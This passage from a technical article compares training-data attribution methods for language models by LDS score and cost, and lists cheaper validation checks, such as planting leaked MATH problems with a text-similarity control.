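STRIDE had the highest LDS at every model size and took about a fifth of LoGra's time, although the times for LoGra and AirRep were extrapolated from partial runs. All the scores are low. The GTE encoder, which has no access to the model under study, came close to LoGra on the three smaller models and beat it on the largest. A projected-gradient score for a pretrained language model may therefore measure little more than text similarity, so it makes sense to include a text encoder in any comparison. Dagli and colleagues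 did not test TRAK.

On fine-tuned models, STRIDE had the highest LDS on Alpaca and Tulu, and AirRep had the highest on the other two datasets, FLAN and SafeRLHF. The SafeRLHF result, 0.461 for AirRep against 0.400 for STRIDE, is weak evidence because it comes from only five subsets. With so few, one unusual subset can change the average over all 500 queries.

### When retraining is impossible

Nobody can pretrain a large language model hundreds of times to check a ranking. Some cheaper checks can still find serious errors:

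1. Run the same code on one of the public collections of retrained networks. If it can't reproduce a published LDS on GPT-2, its scores for a larger model aren't trustworthy either.
2. Score the same queries with two independent models or ensembles of the same small size. If the two lists disagree, at least one of them must be inaccurate. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because both lists can share the same bias.
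3. Train a smaller model on the same data and run the LDS check there. This tests the method and its settings, but the larger model may depend on different examples.
4. If the question is about fine-tuning data, retrain only that stage. When even a few dozen runs are too many, use MAGIC on a handful of queries, at three to five times the training time for each, and correlate its scores with the cheaper method's. If the training run doesn't respond smoothly enough to small changes in the data, *MAGIC* suggests training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, which leaves the data from those steps out of the attribution.
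5. Add one extra training step on the top-ranked examples, as Chang and colleagues did with tail-patching and Li and colleagues did for a model with 70 billion parameters, though this tests only the effect of adding an example late in training.
6. Plant examples with a known effect and see whether the method finds them.

Tests that use planted examples need a control for text similarity. Dagli and colleagues added copies of test problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to a fine-tuning set. The resulting models answered 82 to 90% of the leaked problems correctly. LoGra gave the leaked copy one of its most extreme scores for 62% of the problems, compared with about 1% by chance. AirRep found more of the copies. However, a method that measures influence should find the copies the model memorized more often than the others, and AirRep found 90% of the memorized copies and 94% of the rest.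 It was matching identical text, whether or not the text had affected the model.
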